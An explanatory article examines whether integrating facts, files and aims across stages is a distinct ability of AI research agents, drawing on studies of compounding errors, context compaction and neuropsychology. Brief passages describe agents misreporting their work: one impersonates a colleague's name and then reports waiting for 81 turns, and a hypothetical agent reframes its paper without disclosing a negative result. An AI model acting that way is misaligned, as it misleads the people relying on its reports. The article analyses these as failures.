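# Integration Across Research Stages as a Separate Ability of AI Agents

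## What a research project must carry from one stage to the next

An AI agent is a language model that can use software tools and take many actions to complete a task, instead of giving a single reply. Developers now give agents whole machine-learning research projects, from the first plan to the finished paper. Integration here means keeping a project's facts, files and aims consistent from one stage to the next. Agents often do well on a single stage with clean inputs but fail or contradict themselves when they have to do the whole project. Researchers disagree about why, including whether integration is a separate ability.

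Later stages of a research project depend on the research state left by earlier ones, which consists of context, artifacts and intentions. Context is the decisions that shaped the project and the reasons for them. Artifacts are the files that a stage produces, such as code, configurations, results tables and drafts. Intentions are the question behind the project and the standard for what would count as an answer. Artifacts are the easiest to track because they are saved on disk, whereas reasons and intentions often exist only in a conversation.

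### An example project

Suppose an agent has to find out whether a quality filter for web text improves a small language model. Commercial developers face this kind of question too. Wang, Wu and Lyu write in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) that data teams at leading AI companies routinely train small models to decide which data to use for training large ones.

In the planning stage, the agent decides to train a model with 100 million parameters in three runs on filtered text and three on unfiltered text. Each run will use 2 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The agent will then compare the models' accuracy on a fixed set of reading questions. It decides in advance to count the filter as an improvement only if it raises average accuracy by at least one percentage point.

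When preparing the data, the agent needs to know that the plan calls for training both models on the same number of tokens, and why. The filter keeps 2 billion of the 5 billion available tokens, so the agent has to draw a random sample of 2 billion tokens from the unfiltered text for the baseline model. An agent that had lost the reason might train the baseline on all 5 billion. The experiment then couldn't separate the effect of the text's quality from the effect of its quantity.

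The coding stage needs the two datasets, with their locations and versions. It also needs the plan's decision to tune the learning rate separately on each dataset. The learning rate sets how far each training step changes the model, and its best value depends on the data. Wang and colleagues found that conclusions about data quality can flip after minor changes to such settings.

The agent begins the experiment stage with the scripts and a configuration file for every run. Suppose the first six runs give suspiciously high scores, and the agent discovers that some of the test questions appear in the web text. It removes those pages from both datasets and repeats all six runs. For the analysis stage, it therefore needs to know that the disk holds two sets of results and that only the later set is valid. For the writing stage, it needs the final table, the verdict under the one-point standard,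 an account of the repeated runs, and the original research question.

### Failures between the stages

Each of the following failures could ruin the filter project although every stage, on inspection, looks correct.

During coding, the agent tunes the learning rate on the filtered data and copies the best value into the baseline's configuration. The baseline runs without errors and its training curve looks healthy. Because the two configurations match line for line, a reviewer could easily think the comparison was carefully controlled. Wang and colleagues describe identical settings as the standard protocol for a "fair" comparison, but object that this protocol ignores how the best settings vary with the data. The plan had ruled out copying the value, but the instruction to tune reached the coding stage without the reason for it. *Agon* (2026), which describes an autonomous research system,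 reports a similar real case in which experiments continued under a method other than the planned one, and nobody could see the difference without comparing the code against the plan.

A lost artifact causes an error later, when the agent builds the results table. The analysis script reads a results file from the first round, while the repeated runs saved their results in another folder. The script computes the averages correctly and the table matches the file, but the numbers come from models that had trained on test questions. In *Agon*, result files also ended up where later stages did not look, but the problem came to light because the next stage found nothing. Here it stays hidden because the script finds an old file with the expected name.

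Similar mix-ups occur between scripts and between lists of data. *Confining Nondeterminism* (2026) gives an illustrative example in which a researcher interrupts an agent halfway through a change. The training script already uses a new division of the data, but the evaluation script still uses the old one. Nothing crashes, but the model is now tested on some of its training data. *Towards a Virtual Neuroscientist* (2026), on agents for brain-imaging analysis, calls errors of this kind "state drift". For example, an agent may bring back subjects whom an earlier quality check had excluded.

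A paper can also report every number correctly and still fail to answer the project's original question. Suppose the filtered models beat the baseline by 0.4 points, which does not count as an improvement under the plan's standard. The logs also show that the filtered models reached the baseline's final accuracy in fewer training steps. The agent uses those logs to draft a paper about how filtering speeds up training, and never mentions that the answer to the original question was no. Scientists often change their questions, sometimes rightly, but this agent did so without noticing or telling anyone. The agents in *Agon* made a cruder version of this mistake. While writing, they read only the most recent experiment logs, forgot the hypothesis, and listed experiments without an argument connecting them.

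A reviewer who examined one stage at a time would pass all of this work. The errors show up only when someone compares material from two stages, such as the plan and the baseline's configuration.

### How an agent works

Whether an agent can make such comparisons depends partly on how it is built. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness, or scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, files, memory and a work loop. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "agent" only for the model and its prompting and treats the harness as separate. The wider definition suits research projects better, since no model carries out a project without some harness.

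*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a request to use a tool, for example to run the evaluation script. If the model requests the script, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model replies with a final message, whether or not the project is complete.

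The prompt grows with every round, but it must fit within the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can attend to at one time, including what it writes. *Claude Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's documentation for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of one million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick* by the comparison in Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*. Agents fill such windows faster than people do because tool outputs also count. In a demonstration in He's *Context engineering* (2026), a research agent has to read eight review documents of about 41,000 tokens each, or nearly 330,000 tokens of source material alone.

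When the context window is nearly full, most harnesses use compaction, which replaces the working history with a shorter summary so that the run can continue. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the model to write this summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the model keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, discards redundant tool outputs, and continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. Codex compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold. According to Bolin, part of what replaces the history is an encrypted item, so a person cannot simply read it to find out what was kept.

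The difficulty is choosing what to keep before anyone knows what later stages will need. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* makes this point about every method that permanently discards context. In the filter project, a summary might keep "tune the learning rate" but drop "separately on each dataset", and still read as faithful. The agent can recover some lost details by reopening a training log, but it can't recover a reason that nobody wrote down.

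Files on disk outlast both the context window and the summary, but they help only if the agent writes the right things in them and later opens them. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes AiScientist, a research system built around shared files, and distinguishes two needs that such files serve. Role continuity lets a specialist resume its own earlier work, including what it tried, what it assumed and what it left open. Project continuity lets different specialists rely on the same evidence. In the filter project, the experimenter needs role continuity to remember why it repeated six runs, and the writer needs project continuity to find out that the experimenter repeated them.

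Many harnesses also divide the work among subagents, which a lead agent starts for limited jobs. Each subagent begins with a clean context window. According to Anthropic, it may use tens of thousands of tokens on its job but often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that its model of that name can coordinate hundreds of subagents, or even more than a thousand. A handoff occurs whenever one agent or session takes over work from another. This includes a new session of the same agent, since the model has no memory of the last session unless the harness supplies notes.

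### Task length, context length and memory

In their survey, Chen and colleagues distinguish three properties that people often conflate when discussing long projects. A task's horizon is the number of successive decisions or actions it requires. Context length is the amount of text the model can attend to at once. Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available at a later one.

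Any of these can be large while the others are small. An agent with a short context window can get through a long task if its harness summarises the work along the way, though the summaries may leave out something important. A model with a million-token window may start every session with no memory of earlier ones. An assistant that remembers a user's preferences for months may only ever be given tasks of a few steps.

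The distinction matters for diagnosis. The results table in the filter project was wrong because the agent opened the wrong results file, not knowing that the second file had replaced the first. A larger window would not have prevented this, since both files were small enough to fit in any window. Better storage would not have helped either, because the correct file was already on the disk. A larger window might well have prevented the mistake with the learning rate, if compaction removed the reason for separate tuning.

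Horizon is also harder to measure than it seems. Wang and colleagues, in their work on dependable agents, distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon of an actual run, because repeated failures can stretch a task of twenty operations to eighty. The evaluation organisation METR instead measures a task's length by how long a human expert would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured this way, at which the model's predicted success rate is a stated level, usually 50%. This figure does not measure how long the model can run on its own.

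METR also requires the parts of a long task to depend on one another. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each new problem makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By that standard, the six training runs in the filter project add little to the task's length, since they could all run at once. The second round of runs adds more, because it makes sense only given the results of the first.

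### Is integration a distinct ability?

A component score is an agent's success rate on one stage tested alone, with clean inputs. End-to-end success is its success rate when it carries out the whole project. If component scores fully predicted end-to-end success, there would be little reason to call integration a separate ability. The integration residual is the part of end-to-end failure that component scores do not predict, and the dispute is over whether it exists and what causes it.

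Individual cases rarely settle whether integration is a separate ability. Wang and colleagues discuss the log of an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. In their view, no single step is a familiar model error, and the damage comes from how the steps connect. But the failure could also be explained by one bad step, renaming the account.

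Researchers have offered four explanations for why AI agents struggle with long research projects. The first is that integration is a separate ability. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) lean towards this view in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, where they describe challenges "beyond solving the individual subproblems". The second is that small errors accumulate over many steps, which Chen and colleagues include among the causes in their survey. The third is missing software support. Chen and colleagues, who built AiScientist, attribute much of the difficulty to this and call long-running AI research in part "a systems problem". The fourth is weak judgement. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents can do the engineering but judge poorly which feedback to act on and what would make a result worth reporting.

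## The case that integration is a separate ability

The argument that integration is a separate ability has three premises. First, some agents pass each stage of a project separately but fail the whole project. Second, they fail even when their inputs are good and someone has already divided the project into stages. Third, agents that do equally well on simpler checks can differ widely in how well they respect a project's earlier decisions. If all three are true, agents differ in something that component scores do not measure.

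Researchers who lean toward treating integration as a separate ability usually say so cautiously. Horstmann and colleagues only hypothesize that their agents do "worse on larger problems, even when it is trivial to decompose the problem". They suspect that agents have trouble managing long tasks and finding information in long contexts. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) reviewed 27 papers on agents' failures and concluded that "sub-skill competence does not reliably compose into end-to-end task success". They ran no experiments, so their conclusion depends on the quality of those papers.

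### The evidence for each premise

*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of stages with whole projects in machine-learning research. It turns a published paper on decoding movement from brain recordings into a seven-stage project, from literature review to writing. In end-to-end runs, an agent built each stage on its own earlier work. In stagewise runs, it began each stage in a fresh workspace, with documents describing what the original paper had produced up to that point. Three general-purpose agents did both kinds of run, and all three scored higher in the stagewise runs, by averages of 21.3, 16.7 and 12.2 points out of 100. In the experiment stage, most of the gain came from better results and more complete tests of the project's claims, and less came from running the code.

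Agents show a similar gap on software projects. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses ChainSWE, a test in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when each one started from a correct version of the code, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs, 318 were on bugs that the same agents could fix from a correct version.

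The review by Albayaydh and colleagues includes an example from travel planning. GPT-4, now several generations old, often satisfied any single constraint on a trip but produced a fully valid plan only 0.6% of the time. Later systems reached about 65% by combining stronger models with external programs that checked the plans. That improvement doesn't fit well with the idea that the model lacked an ability, since the added software accounted for part of the gain.

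None of these comparisons separates poor integration from poor inputs. An agent that designs a weak experiment in stage four will get weak results in stage five, even if it follows the design faithfully. In Jiang and colleagues' stagewise runs, the agents also worked from the plans of a successful paper.

The second premise rules out this explanation. Horstmann and colleagues gave agents the instructions for every stage of a neuroscience pipeline, and the agents did worse on three stages whose scores did not depend on their earlier outputs. This is the best support for the premise, but it comes from one pipeline and three runs per agent. The agents also built simpler solutions in the full pipeline, so they may have put less effort into each stage without losing track of anything.

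For the third premise, *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that three models each passed about 69% of tasks when checked only on the requested work and general good practice, but 40%, 32% and 28% when earlier decisions and existing project files also counted. Both sets of checks applied to the same work, however, so the 69% is not a component score. The additional checks may also have required more research skill.

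*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a related pattern among seven models on 36 long AI research and development tasks. Models with similar final results had different bottlenecks. A single score can therefore hide real differences between agents, but those differences could lie in several unrelated skills rather than in integration.

Scores on different tests also predict one another fairly well, which complicates the conclusion. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, against 0.79 within a category. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) predicted scores on four agent benchmarks from about 100 questions taken from cheaper tests, in which models do not work as agents. Across 14 models, the average error was under four percentage points. If such questions predict how well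 an agent will do, a separate ability would explain little of the difference between agents' scores.

But the tasks in those four benchmarks are small. They cost between $0.38 and $1.89 each to run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas Jiang and colleagues allowed 72 hours for one project. An agent fixing a single bug has few earlier decisions to stay consistent with. The result in *PACE* is therefore good evidence against a separate ability for tasks of that size, but weak evidence about whole research projects.

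### What "distinct ability" can mean

People who call integration a distinct ability could mean any of three things. They could mean that it has its own mechanism, a process that keeps a project consistent and that agents do not use for isolated stages. They could mean that it is a separate source of variation, so that agents with equal component scores still differ in integration. Or they could mean that developers can train integration without changing the component skills.

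Integration could have its own mechanism even if component scores predict it well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two hypothetical worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every benchmark. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds. Component scores could therefore predict integration simply because the same companies were working on both.

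After removing the main dimension of general capability from models' benchmark scores, Epoch AI found a second dimension, of borderline statistical significance, on which models did well at agentic tasks and badly at vision and very hard mathematics. Several Claude models ranked highest on it, which the author takes as a sign of Anthropic's priorities. This is slight evidence that skill at agentic tasks can vary somewhat independently of general capability, but the analysis covers models only up to about GPT-5 and provides little information about long projects.

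An ability can also be trainable without having its own mechanism. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, trained a model on 363 long office tasks that involved many tools and no software engineering. Its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. The trained model was better at keeping track of its main goal while it fixed local problems. It also ran formal tests in 73% of its attempts, up from 38%.

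Training can strengthen the habit of running tests before finishing, and a model does not need a special process for it. The experiment also does not show that integration can be trained separately, because Mehta and colleagues trained the model only once and its component skills may have improved too.

Someone deciding which agent to trust with a project cares most about whether integration varies separately from component skills. If two agents have the same component scores and one reliably loses track of the plan, that person needs to know, whatever the mechanism. A developer deciding what to train cares more about whether training aimed at integration improves it.

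### Patients who could not manage several errands

*Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (Shallice and Burgess, 1991) describes a similar puzzle in three patients with injuries involving the front of the brain. All three did well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on various other tests of frontal-lobe function. Yet all three had severe difficulty organising several simple tasks for themselves.

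In one test, patients had 15 minutes to divide among six tasks, with rules about order and timing. In the other, they ran errands on a shopping street while following a set of rules. The patients typically spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out explanations based on memory or motivation. They argued that the patients formed intentions but could not reactivate them later unless something in the situation prompted them to.

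*Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test*, a paper on a later version of the errands test, states that standard tests rarely require people to organise their own behaviour for more than a few minutes or to manage competing tasks. Component tests of AI agents are similar in this respect, because the evaluator supplies the right files and says what to do next. The agent in the filter project that forgot why it should tune the learning rate separately would have had no trouble if someone had reminded it at that moment.

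Later research supports the view that multitasking and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning, vary separately in people. Kievit, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Distinct aspects of frontal lobe structure mediate age-related differences in fluid intelligence*, tested 567 people on both. A model with two abilities fitted the scores well, but a model with one general ability did not. The two abilities correlated at only about 0.33, and different features of the brain predicted them. But the brain feature linked to multitasking accounted for only about 7% of the variation in multitasking.

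But even if complex tasks measure something extra, that does not show that a special mechanism is involved. *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions* (Smith, Pinasco and colleagues, 2022) compared 32 patients with focal brain lesions to 30 people without brain damage. In one test, participants imagined they were at a job interview at a hotel and had nine minutes to divide among three sorting jobs. They could not finish any of the jobs, so the best strategy was to spend three minutes on each. The other tests covered decisions in everyday situations and switching between tasks after spending a shorter or longer time on one.

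The patients did substantially worse on these tests, and lower fluid intelligence did not explain it. But patients who had trouble with one test did not reliably have trouble with the others. Smith and colleagues suggest that complex tasks involve many interacting processes, so damage can disrupt them in many ways. On that account, the patients had no single faculty for managing complex tasks.

The same could be true of AI agents. One might fail because it opens an old file, another because it forgets a constraint, and a third because it stops too early. Component scores would not reflect any of these failures, but "integration" would describe what long projects require rather than a single ability.

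### What a dissociation proves

Neuropsychologists call it a dissociation when a patient passes one kind of test and fails another. A dissociation shows that passing the first test is not enough to pass the second, which is useful to know about an AI agent. But the second test may simply be harder, so a dissociation does not show that the tests draw on different abilities.

Suppose one general ability, scored from 0 to 100, determined success at everything. If each stage test required a score of 60 and the whole project required 80, an agent at 70 would pass every stage and fail the project. A developer could fix this by improving the agent's general ability.

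The usual remedy is to look for the reverse case, someone who fails the supposedly easier test and passes the harder one, because a difference in difficulty can't explain both patterns. Shallice and Burgess's patients don't include such a case. The closest evidence comes from *The relationship between executive functions and fluid intelligence in multiple sclerosis*, in which 36 patients did worse than 42 other people on fluid intelligence and several standard tests of planning and control, but not on a multitasking test. These are group averages, though, and may not describe any one patient. The multitasking test might also not have been sensitive enough to detect a deficit.

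For AI agents, the reverse case, in which an agent is weak at individual stages but good at integrating them, is hard to define. An agent that writes broken code cannot complete a coding project, however well it remembers the plan. Evaluators would need to score consistency separately from quality. They might then find one agent that runs mediocre experiments but always uses the current files, follows the agreed comparison and answers the original question, and another that runs better experiments but contradicts its own plan more often. That pair would be much stronger evidence that integration is a separate ability than one more agent that passes the stages but fails the project.

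Even a pair like that would establish separate variation only. The agents might differ because of their training habits or their harnesses.

### Predictions that would separate the explanations

The view that integration is a separate ability makes different predictions from its three rivals.

| Rival explanation | Experiment | If integration is a separate ability | If the rival is right |
|---|---|---|---|
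| Small errors accumulate | Measure each stage from a clean start, then use the results to predict success on the whole project | Agents succeed less often than predicted | The prediction roughly holds |
| Software support is missing | Give several models the same harness and the same complete record of the research state | Models with equal component scores still differ in consistency | Most of the difference disappears |
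| Judgement is weak | Look at steps that need no judgement, such as opening the file that the plan names | Agents make more mistakes on these steps inside a long project | Mistakes cluster around choices, such as which result to report |

A shortfall in the first experiment would not be enough to show that integration is a separate ability. Peng and colleagues stress that a gap between predicted and actual success reveals a mismatch but not its cause. The stages of a long project may be harder than the stages in the short tests, so researchers have to match their difficulty. They can then rerun the project with the agent's history shortened or its earlier errors repaired. If repairing the errors closes the gap, bad inputs caused it.

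The second experiment has to compare models within one harness. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that the same model can complete longer tasks in a better harness. Advocates of a separate ability can accept this, because a harness can compensate for a weak ability, as a notebook does for a poor memory. The experiment would count against their view only if good records eliminated the differences between models.

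The most demanding prediction is that integration carries over between projects. If it is one ability, an agent that respects earlier decisions better than comparable agents in a language-model project should also do so in a robotics project. Weak correlations across projects, like those Smith and colleagues found between their patients' difficulties, would point to a collection of unrelated faults. If integration is also separately trainable, practice on whole projects should reduce contradictions between stages even when scores on the individual stages stay the same.

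## The case that small step errors explain long failures

An agent could fail most long projects without lacking a separate ability to integrate their stages. If a project has hundreds of steps and every one must go right, even a small chance of error per step makes at least one error likely. On this view, the agent that opened the old results file in the filter project made an ordinary slip of a kind it might make once in several hundred steps. Such a slip would usually not occur in a test of a single stage, because a stage has too few steps.

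### How small errors compound

Suppose that an agent has the same chance of error, e, at every step, that errors at different steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the project. The agent gets one step right with probability 1 − e, and n steps in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this equal to one half and taking logarithms gives the project length that the agent completes half the time:

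n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − e)

At a 1% error rate per step, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is 0.693 / 0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 0.5% it is about 138 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length because −ln(1 − e) almost equals e when the error rate e is small.

| Error rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Success over 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | under 0.01% |
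| 1% | 69 | 13% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 37% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 82% |

The same improvement in step accuracy adds more to the length of task an agent can complete when accuracy is already high. An increase of a tenth of a percentage point adds about 8 steps at 99% accuracy and nearly 350 steps at 99.8%.

An evaluator who tested single steps might not notice the difference between 99% and 99.5% accuracy. Over 200 steps, however, the more accurate agent would succeed almost three times as often, and someone who saw only whole projects might conclude that it had acquired a coherence the other lacked. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes two engineers who see the same progress differently. One checks an agent's code every few hours and cares about its accuracy, so new models seem to improve less and less as they approach 100%. The other cares about the longest task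 the agent can finish, which has no upper limit, and sees continual gains. A jump in the length of projects that agents can complete is therefore weak evidence of a new ability.

### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to time. Using METR's results on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning, he proposed that each agent has a constant hazard. If it has not yet failed, its chance of failing in the next minute of a task is always the same, with minutes measured by how long the work would take a human.

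The chance of success then falls exponentially with task length. If an agent completes tasks of length T50 half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is (1/2) raised to the power t/T50. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

In this model, an agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, determines its success rate at every other length. The length at which it succeeds 80% of the time is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the half-life. METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The model also predicts that the 90% length is about a seventh of the half-life and the 99% length about a seventieth,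 so an agent with a half-life of one hour would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

Ord reasoned that a task contains many subtasks and fails if any one of them fails. The subtasks need not be equal in length, because success in the model depends only on their total duration. He took the model's fit to the data as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

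Ord judged that his curve matched the data about as well as METR's, which has an extra parameter, but he did not compare them formally, so the fit is only suggestive. Humans also did better on long tasks than a constant hazard would predict. They completed about half of the tasks at 1.5 hours, which implies about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20% at that length. This may be because people are better at correcting mistakes, although the human curve also pooled people of different skill.

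Ord later dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that a curve with a declining hazard can still come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if some tasks are harder per minute than others. Researchers therefore have to examine what happens within runs to find out how errors build up.

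### Adding numbers without losing count

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

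The tests used open models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. At a constant 1% error rate, falling below half would have taken 69 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect on the first turn.

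That pattern supports the idea that small errors compound, since differences too small to see in one step became large over many steps. But accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on, which a constant error rate cannot explain.

Sinha and colleagues considered two possible causes of the drop in accuracy over many turns: the growing length of the context and the model's own errors within it. To separate them, they replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, the first models they tested were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy. Adding errors to the history reduced it further. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of errors self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text will follow a record full of mistakes with more mistakes. Models with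 over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

Other experiments support this. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), over 75% of the wrong answers that seven open models gave to multiple-choice questions repeated a wrong answer already in the context. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small coding models scored 6.1 percentage points lower when the context included their own failed attempt. A similar amount of correct code from other tasks did not lower their scores, so the longer prompt did not cause the drop.

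### Does self-conditioning concede the rival view?

This partly supports the view that integration is a separate ability. If a model's accuracy falls during a run, tests of single steps from a clean start will overestimate its success on the whole task, and the shortfall is part of the integration residual. But the cause looks like bad inputs, since a model that works well again once someone corrects its history has not lost the ability to use a history.

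Self-conditioning also cannot explain why error-free runs end so soon. The first error in any run follows a history without errors, so earlier mistakes cannot have caused it. The result for Qwen3-32B counts only error-free runs, so it depends entirely on how often the model errs while its history is still free of errors. Self-conditioning matters for projects that can still succeed after an error, because it makes further errors more likely and recovery harder.

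A less prominent result from Sinha and colleagues gives more support to the rival view. Models were almost perfect over long runs when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers. When they had to keep a running total, they slowly got worse, even if they were given the numbers directly. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is managing state. Keeping a running total is a very small case of keeping a project's facts consistent, and being good at lookup and addition separately did not guarantee that models could do it.

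### Reasoning models

Self-conditioning disappeared in Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to pursue the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. The harness also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have led them to treat each turn as new.

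Telling models to recheck their earlier totals did not reliably help, because the checking used up context and introduced new errors. Showing non-reasoning models only the most recent turns did help. That works for a running total because the last total contains everything the model needs, but a research agent may need to recall a decision from the first hour. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) found that shortening the context made success fall faster as tasks got longer, on tasks such as tracking account balances, although the nine models tested were mostly small or old.

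Reasoning also greatly extended how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of words that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the compounding formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps and Claude's about one in 1,900, so a difference of roughly 0.04 percentage points in step accuracy would account for the fivefold difference in length.

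Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested how errors compound over a longer chain of actions. They had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard procedure that turns a text into a fixed-length code, through 196 tool calls. The model had to carry four numbers exactly from call to call. At an error rate of 1% per call, 14% of runs would succeed. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 were correct, which implies an error rate of about 0.25% per call. Another 71 runs produced no answer, some because Pai and Xian aborted them during development. Counting all 71 as failures would raise the implied rate to about 0.8%.

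When the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning, success collapsed, often within the first 24 calls. This result complicates one of the explanations above, because deleting old reasoning may protect a model from its past mistakes in one task but remove its working memory in another.

### What happens if the assumptions fail

In their survey, Chen and colleagues treat it as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. The compounding formula assumes that errors are independent, that the agent never corrects them, and that all steps are equally hard.

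The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its projects and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, so the formula predicts 13% success over 200 steps. The actual success rate would be about 51%, because all the errors fall in half of the projects. In general, for the same average error rate, more runs have no errors when errors cluster.

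Agents' errors do cluster. In software engineering tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 40.4% of steps were wrong after a wrong step, against 3.0% after a correct one. Either self-conditioning or a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this pattern. If those two rates held throughout, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong in the long run. Applying the formula to that average gives a 37% chance of 20 correct steps in a row, but an agent that starts with no preceding error would have a 54% chance.

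The most direct test on recent models also found a higher success rate than the formula predicts. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 subtasks in simulated business software. The subtasks included renewing an expired login and repairing a rejected request. On average, the models passed 93% of the subtasks when given them separately and 74% of the 20-subtask chains, excluding some chains that no model passed. Success on 20-subtask chains was 33 percentage points higher than the product of the pass rates for the corresponding subtasks.

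Part of that gap comes from the grading. Wan and colleagues checked the final answer and final state, but checked earlier results only where later work depended on them. The models did about as well as if each chain had four independent steps instead of 20. Another part probably comes from correlation between steps, since a model that understands one of the simulated systems tends to do well throughout it. Neither reason supports the hypothesis of a separate ability, under which models should succeed less often than the formula predicts, not more often.

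The formula assumes that an agent never repairs its errors. An agent that does can finish much longer projects than the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has clean, contaminated and failed states. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. If the agent never repairs errors, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step, about 60% do. The percentages are invented, but the example shows that better repair can matter as much as fewer errors.

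Agents repair few of their errors. In long computer-use tasks, *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 recovered from 21.7% of the failed states it had to take over, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 23.7%. GPT-5.5 completed 85.0% of the tasks from a clean start, so being good at the tasks did not make it good at recovering from failures. The assumption that agents never repair errors is therefore only slightly too pessimistic for these tasks.

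Removing an error from an agent's history can hurt its later work if the wrong value is still saved, although self-conditioning might suggest that it would help the agent recover. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 after an agent had saved a wrong value. When they rewrote the history as if the agent had saved the correct value, the share of remaining items that the models got right fell from 50% to 44%. A truthful note about the mistake raised it to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note. Research projects have saved files and records that can stay wrong, unlike the task Sinha and colleagues used.

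Predicting success from an average error rate assumes that all steps are equally difficult. If some are much harder than others, the prediction is too high. Suppose 99 steps each have a 0.1% error rate and one has a 50% error rate. The average is about 0.6%, which gives a predicted success rate of 55%, but the true rate is 45%. Even if the 99 easy steps never failed, success would rise only to 50%.

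In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places. They gave the models the winning strategy and had them make each move separately. Most moves had error rates near zero, but on the larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts did not help, because the models repeated the same mistake. Letting the model work out several future moves before choosing one helped, since a wrong move often led to a visible contradiction. The difficult moves differed between models, so a better average score would not show whether a model could get past the moves it finds difficult.

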